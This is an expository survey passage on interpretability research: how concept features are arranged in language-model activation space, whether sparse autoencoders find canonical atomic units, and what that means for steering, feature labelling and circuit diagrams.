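According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. On this view, "red" and "blue" are as separate as "red" and "Tuesday". A layer need not run out of room for separate concepts, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons. Later layers can still read them easily as long as few are active at once.

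If the colours are separate, something else has to explain why related features point in similar directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* traces this to the training text. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. They trained a small autoencoder to compress each record into fewer numbers, 1,000 in one case, and rebuild it. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, although nothing in the task involved the calendar. PCA on the month columns of the raw records also produced a circle, because the months are correlated in a cyclic pattern in the text.

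This arrangement helps the autoencoder reconstruct its input. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, each adds a little to the reconstruction of the other, which is normally an error but helps when the two words tend to appear together. The arrangement also needs smaller weights. Keeping every word separate takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, one per word, while fully exploiting the correlations takes only about 1,000, one per dimension. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours grouping. Clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay brought them back.

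Features with the same correlations can form different shapes. In an artificial test with twelve features whose correlations followed a cyclic pattern, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. A circle of hues might therefore reflect how tightly a model has to compress its features.

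Correlations over long passages could also bring "red" and "blue" closer together, even though they exclude each other on single tokens. But this account explains how a group forms, not how the model uses it. Mistral's answers to weekday questions depend on the plane of its weekday circle, regardless of how the circle formed. The same paper acknowledges that structure can appear without correlated features, and proposes a separate category of "value-coding" features to explain it.

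### Whether superposition can account for the geometry

Some researchers have argued on forums that feature geometry falls outside the superposition hypothesis. Suppose someone describes every feature of a model in words and lists when and how strongly it fires. A second person then builds a copy of the activation space, placing the features in random, nearly perpendicular directions. In the simplest version of superposition, directions overlap only because the space has too few dimensions to make them all perpendicular, so the copy should be as useful as the original.

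Critics doubt that a copy with random feature directions would be equivalent to the original. In the original, weekdays lie in calendar order, features on related topics lie close together, and the pieces of a split feature point in similar directions. The random copy loses this arrangement, which later layers may depend on. Copying the decoder matrix would restore the arrangement without explaining it.

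One reply to the critics is to add correlations to the hypothesis. The lengths of the directions and the cosines between all pairs determine the whole arrangement, apart from a rotation of the entire space. Eight colours have 28 such cosines, and a large dictionary has hundreds of millions. The critics answer that a table of all these cosines contains the very structure that needs explaining. The experiment with Wikipedia text partly answers this objection by deriving some of the structure from word statistics.

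Another reply is that the argument confuses "linear" with "one-dimensional". Chris Olah addressed this distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Suppose a model represents a hue $\theta$ as

$$h(\theta)=\cos\theta\;u+\sin\theta\;v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions. No single direction means "hue". But the model can still combine a colour with a shape by adding their vectors, and it can make the colour more vivid by scaling $h$. In this sense, a multi-dimensional feature is still linear.

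*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the idea of features as directions, notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The hue circle is not linear if the feature is the angle $\theta$. Red is at 0° and cyan is at 180°, so their average angle is 90°, but the average of their vectors is zero rather than the vector at 90°. The same circle is linear if the features are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$.

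*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* likewise presents its circular features as a refinement of the linear hypothesis and calls the evidence preliminary. The refinement keeps the idea that concepts add together but drops the requirement that each concept have a single direction. Researchers still have to decide which directions belong together and whether the space those directions span holds separate values or a continuum.

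### A variable with several values

If colours exclude each other, one variable describes them more briefly than eight separate features. Suppose that every token has exactly one of eight equally common colours. Naming the colour takes $\log_2 8=3$ bits. A code that treats the colours as eight independent features, each firing one time in eight, needs

$$8\left(\tfrac18\log_2 8+\tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87\right)\approx4.35\text{ bits}$$

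The additional 1.35 bits come from allowing for combinations that never occur. If the eight features were independent, exactly one would be active on only 39% of tokens, and $-\log_2 0.39$ is about 1.35.

The saving nearly disappears for a rare concept. Suppose only one token in a hundred has a colour, and the eight colours are again equally common. The table gives the average number of bits needed to record which features fire, but not how strongly.

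| Description | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| One variable: no colour, or one of eight | 0.1108 |
| Eight independent colour features | 0.1109 |
| Eight colour features and a "colour" feature, all independent | 0.1916 |

Exclusion alone saves less than 0.1% of the bits, because rare independent features would hardly ever fire together anyway. The variable saves 42% when the dictionary also contains a general "colour" feature, because any specific colour already implies that this feature is active, so recording it separately wastes bits. For rare concepts, the description-length argument therefore supports grouping parents with their children far more than grouping exclusive siblings.

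A shorter description is useful to a researcher but does not show that the model uses the variable. Better evidence comes from the seven separate weekday states in Llama-3.1-8B and from Park and colleagues' proof that a model needs a simplex to be able to assign any probabilities to the values of a concept. The main difficulty is that the variable allows only one value at a time, so mixed colours such as purple cause the same problem as they do for the H-SAE.

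### A manifold

A manifold allows values in between, and distances on it reflect similarity. Orange lies near red, for example, whereas eight separate labels would not show that the two are similar. Bhalla and colleagues also cite work in which the shape of a representation reflects uncertainty between values. A point between red and orange might then represent uncertainty about which colour is correct.

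Locating a hue in one of eight equal ranges takes 3 bits, and each doubling of precision adds one. The extra bits are worthwhile only if the model distinguishes the finer hues. The steering experiments on colour in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that its output changes smoothly along the manifold, but Gupta and colleagues found little of significance between the days on the same model's weekday circle.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the term "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope, and they leave open whether real representations meet the strict mathematical definition. They also note that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry in some form. The manifold view therefore implies that single features are the wrong place to look for this information, not that SAEs lose it.

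### No privileged unit

The three views so far assume that the model has definite units and that a good enough method could find them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether SAEs can. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

Small dictionaries are incomplete. The study extends the earlier forum post on stitching, which found many features in a larger GPT-2 SAE with no close counterpart in a smaller one. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure". The larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher on tokens where this feature is active than on other tokens, while the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher, so the smaller SAE seems to lack the information altogether.

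Apart from its novel features, a larger SAE's features cover much the same information as those of a smaller one. Swapping a group of the smaller SAE's features for the matching group from the larger one usually makes the code sparser and the reconstruction better. Leask and colleagues gradually expanded a dictionary of 768 features into one of 12,288 by alternately adding novel features and making these swaps. Some features in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations of those features.

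Researchers tested whether the features in large dictionaries are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on the model's activations. The first SAE had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

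Descriptions of a feature's parts were often enough to identify the feature. The language model GPT-4o-mini used them to pick the right feature description out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained its encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

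However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The four wrong answers in each question were random features, so a rough description could be enough to rule them out. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They don't rule out canonical units, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

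Paulo and Belrose's comparison of random seeds showed that uniqueness fails as well. An SAE could also work well without finding any units of the model. In a space where the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie close to other sentences about blue things and to other sentences about boats. An SAE could describe this space well with a "blue" feature and a "boat" feature, even though the space is organised by distance.

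### A theory of atomic features

We would also expect dictionaries to vary if fixed units exist and each SAE recovers only some of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) developed this idea into a theory, building on their work in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ atoms, each a fixed direction with a non-negative strength, and that no two such sums give the same activation.

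Peng and colleagues prove that if the inputs include every combination of $K$ atoms, no exact dictionary can use fewer active features. An exact dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many active ones. For example, a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves space if the two always appear together. But describing a tree on its own would require that word plus a second one to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better when trees also appear alone.

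Real SAEs have too few features to hold every atom. For these, the theory includes a recovery principle. If $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is active, then a good dictionary of $m$ features recovers every atom that satisfies

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where the atoms are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. An atom must therefore be common compared with everything too rare to fit in the dictionary. This guarantee is weak. If the probabilities fall with the square of an atom's rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt m$, which is only 362 for a dictionary of 131,072 features if the constant factor is 1. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

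The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
- A parent that disappears when its feature splits should return in a still larger SAE, alongside its children.

To test them, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger sizes. Matching features by firing pattern instead of direction gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, which depend strongly on the data, had a median overlap of 1%.

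The third prediction is the most surprising because it reverses the usual account of splitting. The table shows what share of test words with each two-letter beginning activated one model's general feature for words starting with "a".

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

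Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. For a family with the atoms "colour", "red" and "blue", a dictionary with one feature learns a mixture that fires on both colours. A dictionary with two features learns "colour plus red" and "colour plus blue", so neither feature fires on both colours. A dictionary with three can learn all three atoms. Sparsity matters as well as size. The larger SAEs were allowed more active features, and the dip in the table disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller ones the same number.

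This result does not contradict Dorrell's proof that an L1 penalty removes strictly nested features. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, and they assume that the limit matches the true number of atoms, which nobody knows for a real model.

On this account, related features may also point in similar directions because they are molecules that share an atom. Among 22 features for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.01 in one of 131,072. If this holds for other concepts, much of the geometry in the superposition debate may come from SAEs that are too small or too sparse.

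The theory allows mutual exclusion. Its proof for hierarchies covers families in which exactly one child is active at a time, so "red" and "blue" can be separate atoms and still never fire together. Only the pattern of when each feature fires is fixed in such a family. The child's direction can vary, because the dictionary can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child and let the parent fire more strongly.

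Peng and colleagues also tried to account for manifolds. They took eight colour features from their largest dictionary and recorded their activations on 374 vivid colours, written as hex codes. PCA on these activations, without the decoder directions, produced a colour manifold like the one in the original embeddings. The same features also fired on colour words in several languages and on paintings. But an SAE that tiles a hue circle with overlapping features would give the same result, since neighbouring tiles fire together. The experiment therefore shows that atoms are compatible with a manifold, but not which is more basic. Peng and colleagues also chose the features and filtered the colours by exploratory inspection.

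Decomposing features cannot by itself show which dictionary contains the basic units, because it works in both directions. Leask and colleagues break the features of a large SAE into parts that resemble the features of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues instead describe a "transform" feature from a dictionary of 4,096 features as a mixture of features from their largest dictionary, including ones for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise.

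Features that persist across dictionary sizes are better evidence, and they weaken the claim that everything depends on the dictionary. They do not rule out manifolds, because features that finely tile a manifold can also match across SAEs. About 30% of the directions did not persist, even in a fairly small dictionary. The tests cover only whole-text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

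### Consequences for steering, labels and circuits

If colours are independent directions, adding the "green" direction should be enough to make a model treat something as green. If colour is a variable that takes one value at a time, the researcher must also remove "red", or both values will be active at once. If the hues lie on a circle, adding "green" alone can produce a third colour. For example, with eight evenly spaced hues added at equal strength, red and green give a point halfway between orange and yellow, with 77% of red's vividness, while red and cyan cancel out.

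Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features is often unreliable, though they do not test how many failures it explains. Pushing along one direction can move the activation off the manifold, into a region the model rarely encounters. A safer intervention replaces one value with another or moves along the curve between them.

They expect similar problems when researchers label features one at a time. For example, a feature that fires on every year with the same last digit makes little sense without the features for decades. Labels for whole groups are not always better, since SASA's blocks scored lower on written descriptions than ordinary SAE features. Peng and colleagues favour larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity, in which the confusing "transform" feature separates into features that are each easy to label. A researcher can try both approaches. In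 a larger dictionary, a feature that covers one part of a manifold should remain hard to interpret alone, while a mixture of unrelated atoms should split into separate features.

Grouping could also simplify circuits. If eight colour features in one layer influence eight in the next, a diagram of single features may need 64 links, while a diagram with one colour variable per layer needs one link and a rule for how the first variable's value determines the second's. This is simpler only if the rule is short, such as "keep the same colour". For an arbitrary relation, the rule would have to include the same 64 numbers.

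Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good candidate for this simplification. One count can replace ten features in the rule, which compares the count with the line width and the length of the next word. But some features respond differently to the same count in long lines or near the end of a line. A diagram with only one count would hide that difference, so before merging a group of features into one node, a researcher should check that they have the same effects on later layers.
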